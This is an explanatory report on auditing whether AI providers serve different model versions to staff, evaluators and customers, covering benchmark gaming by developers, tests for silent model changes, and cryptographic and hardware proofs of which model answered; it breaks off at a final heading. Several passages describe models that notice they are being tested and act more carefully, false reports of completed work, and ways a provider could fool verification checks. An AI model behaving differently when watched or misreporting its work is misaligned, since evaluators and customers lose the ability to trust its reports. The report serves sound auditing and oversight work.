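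The team followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so there is no independent confirmation. Coverage is also limited, since only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, returned log probabilities. Anthropic's API didn't return them, according to a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues.

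The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which the model gives its two highest-scoring tokens almost equal scores. If an update moves two tied scores 0.1 apart, the odds at temperature 1 change only from even to about 1.1 to 1, which would take thousands of answers to notice. A lower temperature magnifies the change because the model divides the scores by the temperature first. At 0.01, the odds become e^(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000 to 1, so the lower-scoring token, which used to appear half the time, almost never appears.

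The method finds such prompts by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs tested. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with the next cheapest text-only method.

Tracking shows when the public version changed, and a tester can compare that date with the company's announcements or with a leak. But it covers only the product the tester queries. During Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026, Anthropic said the API was unaffected, so a monitor on the API would probably have shown no change while customers of the coding tool got worse results.

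### The app against the API

Outsiders can also compare two public routes to the same model. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Claude replied through the API that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", but in the claude.ai app it firmly rejected the idea. Answers to other simple questions about climate differed in similar ways. Anthropic and Meta had also told Proof News that election safeguards in their chatbots did not extend to their APIs.

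The article was good reporting but not a statistical test. It doesn't give repeated answers to each question, so readers can't tell how often each product would have hedged. Anthropic also updated the API while the reporter was working on the story, and the new version answered a question about bribery that the old one had declined.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much more carefully in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini products on nine benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. They opened a fresh browser each time and turned off memory and, where possible, web search. They submitted the same prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two could not explain a difference.

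On average, the API was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the apps. Its answers were also more consistent. Two attempts at the same question were 2.1 points more likely to be both right or both wrong. For ChatGPT, the gap between app and API was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API. The researchers then gave the API the system prompts circulating online for each app and varied the sampling and reasoning settings, but this did not reliably close the gap.

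Wang and colleagues could only match each app with the closest model name in the API, because companies generally don't reveal which exact weights the app uses. The gap might therefore come from different weights, hidden instructions or something else. Even so, whether a customer uses the app or the API can matter about as much as a model upgrade.

Neither the app nor the API always behaves better. Earlier experiments found that the apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs, except for DeepSeek's. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and referred people to help 40 times less often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate a pseudo-scientific claim and found that Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through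 the API, but 0 in 13 of 15 attempts on the web. A researcher who tested only the API would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what website users saw.

Employees may well reach the model through a third route, with its own prompt and tools. These studies make it plausible that this route would give noticeably different answers even with the same weights, but they don't show whether those answers would be better.

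### One group of accounts against another

A company could also serve different versions to different customers, such as free and paying users or people in different countries. To test for this, a researcher sets up two groups of accounts that are alike except for one feature and asks them the same questions. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) shows how much work this takes. The researchers, who weren't studying chatbots, planned 80 accounts for each of 14 invented personas, 1,120 in all, but could deploy only 826 because of verification failures.

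The number of accounts matters more than the number of answers. A company may put a whole account into an experiment, in which case a thousand answers from that account only show which version it was given. The tester should therefore shuffle the labels between accounts, keeping each account's answers together. With three accounts in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 10 percent, and even a very large difference could not pass a 5 percent test. With four accounts in each group, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9 percent.

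Outsiders can create free and paid accounts, but not employee accounts. Anthropic ran one experiment in spring 2026 only for employees, so outsiders couldn't have detected it from customer accounts, however many they tested.

### False alarms

Some randomness remains even when a tester sets the temperature to zero. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Cai and colleagues compared commercial APIs with their own copies of two open models at the least random setting. In 100 queries, the outputs never matched exactly, so a test that required identical text would have wrongly flagged every provider as serving a different model.

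Differences in prompts and settings cause larger errors. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its configuration in 26 ways. Minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, triggered an alarm for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31 percent of audits. Moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, triggered one for DeepSeek Flash at least 99 percent of the time. These are false alarms when testing whether someone replaced the model, but correct ones when testing whether two groups of users get different behaviour. The employee instructions in Claude Code would have been this kind of difference.

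The way an app displays answers can also mislead testers. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, ChatGPT's app began its GPT-5.4 answers with a short statement of what the model was going to do, while the API left that statement out. Anyone comparing the length of the answers would have found a difference from that statement alone.

Repeated testing produces more false alarms. A test run every hour at the 5 percent significance level would produce about 438 a year on an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by counting a change only if the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so their 37 cases probably leave out smaller changes.

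Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when real substitutions are rare. Brückner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) fingerprinted 165 models from one-token answers with an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning that the test missed 7.3 percent of real differences and raised false alarms on 7.3 percent of matching pairs. If 20 of 1,000 endpoints were serving the wrong model, the test would catch about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 72 others, so about four out of five alarms would be false. An alarm is therefore weak grounds for accusing a provider, though it does justify running a second, independent test.

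### The missing reference sample

All these tests compare two sets of answers. To find a gap between staff and public versions, a tester would need answers from the staff version, which outsiders don't have. For open models, testers can use the published weights as the reference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for example, checks where an API's answers rank among those of a genuine copy on the tester's own machine, so it works only for models that people can download. For closed models such as Claude, Miao and colleagues used the developer's official API as the reference. This comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but it treats whatever the developer gives the public as genuine.

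Published outputs are the easiest substitute for direct access to a developer's internal model. Developers publish sample conversations and announce results that their unreleased models helped to produce. A tester could send the same prompts to the public version and see whether it ever answers as well. But the published answers are usually single examples that someone selected, perhaps edited, and produced with unknown instructions and tools. If the public version gives an answer that good once in 20 attempts on average, a company that ran it 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one to publish. That answer would look like evidence of a better internal model even though it came from the public version.

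Employees' public work is no better as a reference, since people revise it before publishing and Claude Code's undercover mode removes signs that the model was involved. Waiting until an internal model goes on sale gives much cleaner data, because anyone can then compare it with the older model customers had been using. But the comparison comes too late to help those customers, and the developer may have retrained the model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model.

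After a leak, outsiders can build an imitation of the staff version. They could add Claude Code's employee-only honesty rules to a public Claude model, give it tasks on which some checks fail, and count the false reports with and without the rules. This would measure the rules' effect on that model, but it would not reproduce the whole staff version, since the leak revealed only part of it. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy of a chatbot is unlikely to be faithful if the tester doesn't know the underlying model and the system prompt. For example, Wang and colleagues still found a gap after adding the circulating prompts.

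An employee willing to help could supply sample answers from the model staff use. A script could ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each in a few minutes. To prevent selective reporting, the outside tester should fix the prompts, the number of answers and the analysis in advance, and the employee should return every answer. The employee should also run the same prompts on the public version. The employee would probably be breaking confidentiality rules, and without hardware or cryptographic proof, outsiders would still have to trust that the answers came from the version staff normally use. Outside evaluators with official access could not necessarily replace the employee, because a developer may give them a variant that neither staff nor customers use.

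Even a genuine sample of this kind would show only that the versions differ. To learn whether the staff version is more reliable, the employee would have to run tasks with known outcomes on both versions and count how often each misreported them. If the false-report rates were 29.5 and 16.7 percent, like those in the leaked comment about Capybara, about 170 tasks per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 10 and 7 percent, the employee would need about 1,350 tasks per version, which one person would have difficulty running without the company noticing.

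## When the version that is tested is not the version that is sold

Few customers can run hundreds of tasks on a model before they buy it, so most rely on published test results. The developer often supplies the model for those tests and can supply a version that neither its staff nor its customers use. In two cases from 2025, the version that received a widely reported score differed from the one the developer released.

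### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

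where R_A and R_B are their scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time.

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put Maverick in second place, and credited the score to "an experimental chat version". According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta also labelled the tested model as optimised for conversation.

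Outsiders noticed the difference quickly because they could run the released weights themselves. Interconnects' *Llama 4* reports that many people found Maverick behaved drastically differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. They then found the explanation in the wording of Meta's post.

On 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the released version to the site. In these contests, the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). By 12 April, the released Maverick was in 32nd place. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* notes that it ranked behind older models such as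 GPT-4o.

The drop from second to 32nd measures how much less voters liked the released version than the experimental one. It doesn't show that the experimental version was more capable or more truthful, and tuning a model for approval can make it less truthful, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. There is also no public evidence that Meta's staff used the experimental version for their own work.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. As heise points out, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. LMArena replied that Meta's reading of the policy wasn't what it expected from developers, and changed the policy.

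Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what LMArena found. The episode also damaged Meta's credibility. When the company published good scores for its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) mentioned the earlier manipulation and treated the new scores as provisional until independent experts had confirmed them.

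### OpenAI's two versions of o3

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published scores for a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). This was on 20 December 2024, almost four months before OpenAI released o3. ARC Prize then tested the released model in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Both sets of scores come from the 100 semi-private tasks in the test's first edition.

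| Version of o3 | Setting | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Low compute, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | 20 December 2024 |
| Preview | High compute, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | 20 December 2024 |
| Released | Low reasoning effort | 41% | 22 April 2025 |
| Released | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | 22 April 2025 |
| Released | High reasoning effort | No valid score; 37 of 100 tasks returned | 22 April 2025 |

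The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The preview's lower score, 75.7 percent, is about 23 points above the released model's 53 percent. With 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.757 × 0.243/100 + 0.53 × 0.47/100), or about 6.6 points, so the gap is roughly three and a half standard errors. At medium effort, the released model failed to return answers to seven tasks, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. If it had solved all seven, it would still have scored only 60 percent.

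OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. It had tuned the released one for chat and product use and added the ability to read images. Customers also could not buy as much computing power per question as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75 percent of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly. ARC Prize had not tested a preview without that training, so outsiders can't tell how much practice on the puzzles, computing power and the change of model each contributed to the gap.

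The disclosure was better than in Meta's case. ARC Prize reported the preview's training data and computing budget alongside its scores in December, and on the day of o3's release it added a note that the released version was different. But someone who read about the 87.5 percent in December could not have known that OpenAI would sell a different model under the same name. Producing the high-compute result also cost far too much for ordinary use. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at about $4,560 per task, compared with about $27 at low compute and $5 to pay a person.

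Because the preview's budget was variable, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include its cost. This prevents a developer from presenting an extremely expensive score as an ordinary one, but the developer could still change the model between the test and the release.

### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also get a flattering score by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues studied this practice on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using records of about two million contests. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that read images, while Google had tested 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

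Picking the best result raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate based on a limited number of votes, so some come out too high and some too low, and the developer keeps the highest. If N identical variants have true score β and a standard error of σ, the best of them will on average score

E[max] = β + c_N × σ

where c_N is about 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants would appear about 20 points better than it really is.

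The researchers tried this on the live site by entering one Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected in its published reply that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is indeed consistent with chance. But the concern is that a developer can pick the lucky result, and the experiment shows that luck alone can move a model several places. The effect on voters' choices is much smaller than the change in rank suggests, because a 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52 percent of contests.

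The organisers had a stronger objection to the size of the claimed effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing, but they report it as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that any such figure depends on how much the variants differ, and the researchers assumed a value for this. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

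New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of having found, through dozens of trials, the variant that voters like best. The organisers consider this a benefit, because it helps developers identify their best model. That is reasonable if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality, but a developer could equally be selecting for length, formatting or flattery.

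The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, while the organisers say they published the policy in March 2024 and let any developer take part. They also say they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison found this answer disappointing because a developer could still enter dozens of models and hide every score except the best.

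Developers can also train on the test's own material. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training examples from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other kinds of task. Arena's organisers note that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one test without becoming much better in general.

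### What changed by 2026

The researchers wanted Arena to publish every private variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Since September 2025, it has labelled the scores of models tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

Arena's rules now address the Llama 4 problem. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026 edition) requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can be tested again.

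The same edition let developers choose the system prompt for their model. The model on the site could therefore have had instructions that API customers didn't get, even if the model itself was identical. A later edition, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence about system prompts but still lets developers test several variants privately.

No case as clear as Llama 4 has become public on Arena in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no model removed between January and 26 October because the tested version differed from the released one. This is only weak evidence that no such mismatches occurred, since Arena records retired models elsewhere and would first have to notice the difference.

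The closest parallel is Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the model's scores on four of its rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but Fable 5 had just returned from its export ban. Arena may have decided that the earlier votes no longer applied to the product, which would mean that the version had changed under the same name.

Many of Arena's entries now list the reasoning effort, such as "max" or "high", and some name the harness. A customer who uses a lower setting can at least see that the score may not apply. In October, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions to measure unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completion. If customers care about the index, developers will have a reason to make their models more reliable, but also to submit an unusually careful version.

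### Why evaluators sometimes need a special version

Testing a special version can be legitimate. Developers use helpful-only models, for example, to measure dangerous abilities. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards for the tests and said so when they published the results that August.

Relaxing safeguards helps testers find the most harm a model could do. If a model without filters can't complete a dangerous task, the same model with filters probably can't either. But a customer who wants to know how often a model reports its work truthfully needs results for the version on sale, with its usual instructions, settings and fallback models.

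Test results from a special version mislead people when a developer or journalist presents them as if they described the product. An evaluator can reduce this risk by reporting the exact version and settings tested, and by running at least part of the test on the version customers buy.

### When a developer can recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions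 while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

An AI developer could recognise an evaluator by its account, payment details, network address or questions, and send its requests to a more careful version of its model. There is no public evidence that a major developer has done this to deceive an evaluator, but the developer controls the servers, so the evaluator can't rule it out by looking at the answers.

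Research on manipulated audits, much of it about discrimination in automated decisions, has reached a general conclusion about this problem. If a company can recognise an auditor's questions, good answers to them prove little about how it treats anyone else. Suppose a developer recognises a share r of an evaluator's requests and answers them with a special version whose false-report rate is T. The public version answers the rest, with a rate of P. The evaluator observes

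q = rT + (1 − r)P

Since T can't be below zero, the public rate could be as high as q/(1 − r). If the evaluator finds false reports in 5 percent of tasks, the public rate can be at most:

- 5 percent, if the developer recognises none of the requests
- 10 percent, if it recognises half
- 50 percent, if it recognises nine in ten
- 100 percent, if it recognises 95 in 100

Asking more questions makes the estimate of q more precise, but only a smaller r lowers this limit. Bad answers are more informative than good ones, because a developer that recognised the evaluator would have had a strong reason to avoid giving bad ones.

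Test results can be too favourable even when the evaluator and the customers have the same version, because a model may detect that it is being tested. The reasoning of recent models sometimes includes statements that a scenario looks artificial, and the models may then behave more carefully.

### Buying access, donated records and named versions

The simplest way for an evaluator to make itself harder to recognize is to buy access as an ordinary customer. It opens accounts that the developer can't link to it, pays the normal price and asks realistic questions at a normal pace. It should use the same app or API as the customers whose experience it wants to describe. This works less well for products such as Mythos, which the developer sells only to verified customers.

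An evaluator can also ask customers to donate records of their conversations. The developer answered those requests before anyone had chosen them for a test, so it couldn't have given them special treatment. The evaluator can then submit the same prompts through its official test access and compare the two sets of answers statistically. It needs the date and settings of each conversation, because an update or a different setting could also cause a difference. People may be more likely to donate conversations that went badly, so the records alone could overstate how often the model fails. Repeating the same prompts partly corrects for this, but the evaluator also has to reproduce any earlier messages, files and saved memories that influenced the original answer. Many users would not want to share those.

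The evaluator can also require the developer to commit in advance to a named version. The commitment should cover the weights, system prompt, reasoning effort, filters and fallback models, and any later change should require a new name. Arena's written confirmation is a basic form of this commitment. It gives the site a clear reason to remove a model if someone finds that the tested version differs from the one sold, which LMArena lacked when Meta submitted its experimental Maverick. But the evaluator still has to find the difference, unless the developer can prove which weights produced an answer.

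Even a perfectly kept commitment to one version would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars in the laboratory ran the same software as the cars on the road. A developer could likewise commit to one version that treats evaluators differently. An evaluator therefore also needs purchases or donated records that the developer could not have recognised as a test.

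## Proving which model produced an answer

A developer that promises to serve one named version of a model can support that promise with evidence about the computation. This usually starts with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash without revealing the weights, and cannot later pass off a different model as the original.

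The hash alone doesn't show which model produced a particular answer, because a company could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Secure hardware, repeated computation and cryptographic proofs can each show this, but they require very different amounts of resources.

### Hashes and secure hardware

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a list of hashes of the software it has loaded. This signed list is called an attestation.

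Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using enclaves to tie a model's test results to the answers customers get:

1. The developer loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions and a scoring program. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement with the score and the hashes of the model, questions and program. The statement goes into a public log.
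3. An enclave that serves customers loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the log. It sends each answer with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the model's score.

The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the log. Under this system, the experimental and released versions of Meta's Maverick would have had different hashes, so the LMArena score could not have passed as the released model's.

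The prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave and 12 cents on the GPU. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22 times, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, but at the time such enclaves could not span several GPUs, as the largest models require.

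Customers also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware would let customers choose which one to trust, but a flaw in any of them could expose the model or the test questions.

Under the proposal, the tested version of a model can also differ from the one sold. If a model is too big for the audit enclave, the developer can compress it inside an enclave and have the auditor test the smaller copy. The signed record proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge exam and the uncompressed one 58.9 percent, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

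### Re-running a sample of answers

A checker with a trusted copy of the weights can repeat the computation for some of the answers a provider has logged. Checking whether the text matches doesn't work, because computers round the result of each addition, and processing requests in batches can change the order of the additions and therefore the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model that always chose the most likely word gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

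*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal signals. As the model writes, the provider records the 128 largest values in its last layer once every 32 tokens, using the largest because rounding affects them less. The provider packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint and sends it with the answer. The checker then runs the text through the trusted copy and compares the values. Computers store these values in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent for the rough size and further digits for the detail. The answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits are too far apart.

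At most 28 exponents differed when the provider had run the right model, even across different chips and software, compared with at least 125 when it had run another model. A hidden system prompt to praise tacos in every answer was also detectable, because it changed at least 67 exponents. Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and no misses in these tests.

Checking an answer is much faster than writing it, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its words at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model using strangers' computers and checked their work with TOPLOC. It reports that checking is up to 100 times faster. The project paid for valid work and penalised invalid work. The strangers did not know which answers it would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

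TOPLOC shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer and then run the text once through the advertised model to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues also expect it to be much harder to detect minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning, which are among the easiest ways to make a staff version more careful.

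The DiFR method closes the first of these gaps by checking how the model picked each word. The software adds a random number to the model's score for each candidate word and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce them. Suppose "blue" scores 5.0 and "green" 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 to blue and 0.9 to green. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the provider should have written "green". If it wrote "blue", the checker records a gap of 0.3. In general, the gap for a word t is

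δ = max over i of (ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T × gₜ)

where ℓ is the model's score, g is the random number and T is the temperature. Rounding occasionally produces a small gap when two totals are nearly equal. A different model produces gaps more often, and larger ones.

In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method reliably detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, while subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. It also detected compression when the provider adjusted the model's temperature until its average statistics looked right, a trick that defeated a simpler check. The provider only has to send the text and the seed.

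#### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider substitutes another model on 1 percent of requests. If a checker picks 300 logged answers at random and each check is perfect, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If the rate of substitution is only 0.1 percent, that chance falls to about 26 percent, and the checker needs roughly 3,000 answers to get back to 95 percent.

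Real checks are imperfect. If each one catches only 80 percent of substitutions, the 95 percent chance of detection falls to about 91 percent. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, 300 checks of a completely honest provider also have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The checker would then have to distinguish an honest provider, with about three expected alarms, from a dishonest one with about six, which takes a larger sample. Answers can also be too short to judge alone, and pooling them with honest ones dilutes the evidence, as it does in output-only tests.

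The calculation also holds only if the log is complete and the provider can't predict the sample. A provider should therefore publish a hash of each day's log before it learns which answers the checker has chosen, and customers should be able to confirm that the log includes their own conversations. Checkers without access to seeds can ask questions at temperature zero, where random numbers don't affect the answer. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only for those requests.

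Re-running answers also requires the weights. Anyone can therefore check a company that serves an open-weight model, and some need checking. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which some providers' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version in how they used tools. Only the developer, or someone it trusts with a copy of the weights, can re-run answers from Claude or GPT. A developer could let an outsider run the check inside an enclave, but the outsider would again have to trust the hardware maker.

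### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a customer that a particular model computed an answer, without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that works like a hash but also lets the developer prove facts about them. The developer then computes the answer, keeps the intermediate values and uses them to build a proof. The customer can check the proof with only the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

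The customer can check the proof without repeating the whole computation. Most of a language model's work consists of large sums, and a method called sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists sumcheck among the main building blocks of these proofs.

For example, let g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose the developer claims that the values of g add up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

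1. The developer adds up over y and sends the result, p(x) = 5x + 3. The checker confirms that p(0) + p(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 4, which gives p(4) = 23. The developer now sends g(4, y) = 8 + 7y, and the checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 5, and confirms that g(4, 5) really is 8 + 7 × 5 = 43.

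A developer that falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong line in the first round. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the wrong line almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random x. The developer then has to defend that value, and the last step shows that it is false. In a real proof, the final value depends on the secret weights, and the developer proves that it is consistent with the commitment.

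Proving which model produced an answer takes far longer than computing the answer. In January 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that an early system, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model, assuming it proved each token separately. Newer systems prove the whole text together and run much faster.

FlashProve, a research prototype, works on the largest model so far, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic published the prototype on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes the developer 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes a customer 17 to 21 seconds on an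 ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system for models of about 32 billion weights. The system proves a 4,096-token request for about 6.4 cents of GPU time. The table compares the three systems, though they ran on different GPUs and with different security settings.

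| System | Model tested | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | About 2.5 | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 | About 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 44 | About 141 MB | No |

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights entirely. Sable as built therefore suits open models, and FlashProve is closer to what a company like Anthropic would need.

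FlashProve uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software uses to process the same text. A company could reduce this by proving only a random sample of its answers, but proving one in 100 would still increase its GPU time by up to about 70 to 95 percent. The increase would be somewhat smaller in practice because generating text takes longer than processing existing text.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Both systems replace the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers so that the result is exactly repeatable. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model produced a different next word from the normal one at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If positions are independent, a 6.8 percent rate means that a 100-token answer would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times.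 As that estimate would suggest, none of the 192 ordinary answers described in Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* matched the whole-number model at every position. A company that wanted exact proofs would have to sell the whole-number version.

FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Its main benchmark checked one token per request, although Anthropic also tested checking every token and measured no slowdown. FlashProve doesn't prove that the software picked words at random as promised, and it can't detect when the provider cut a reply short. Sable covers both. Anthropic verified FlashProve's protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but this doesn't guarantee that the fast software follows the protocol.

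Other researchers accept less certainty in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all its intermediate values, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. But the checker sees some of the weights, and a single check can miss a small change. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves the computation in only some of a model's layers. It worked on a 70-billion-weight model, but that result comes from one run.

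### What a proof about the weights leaves out

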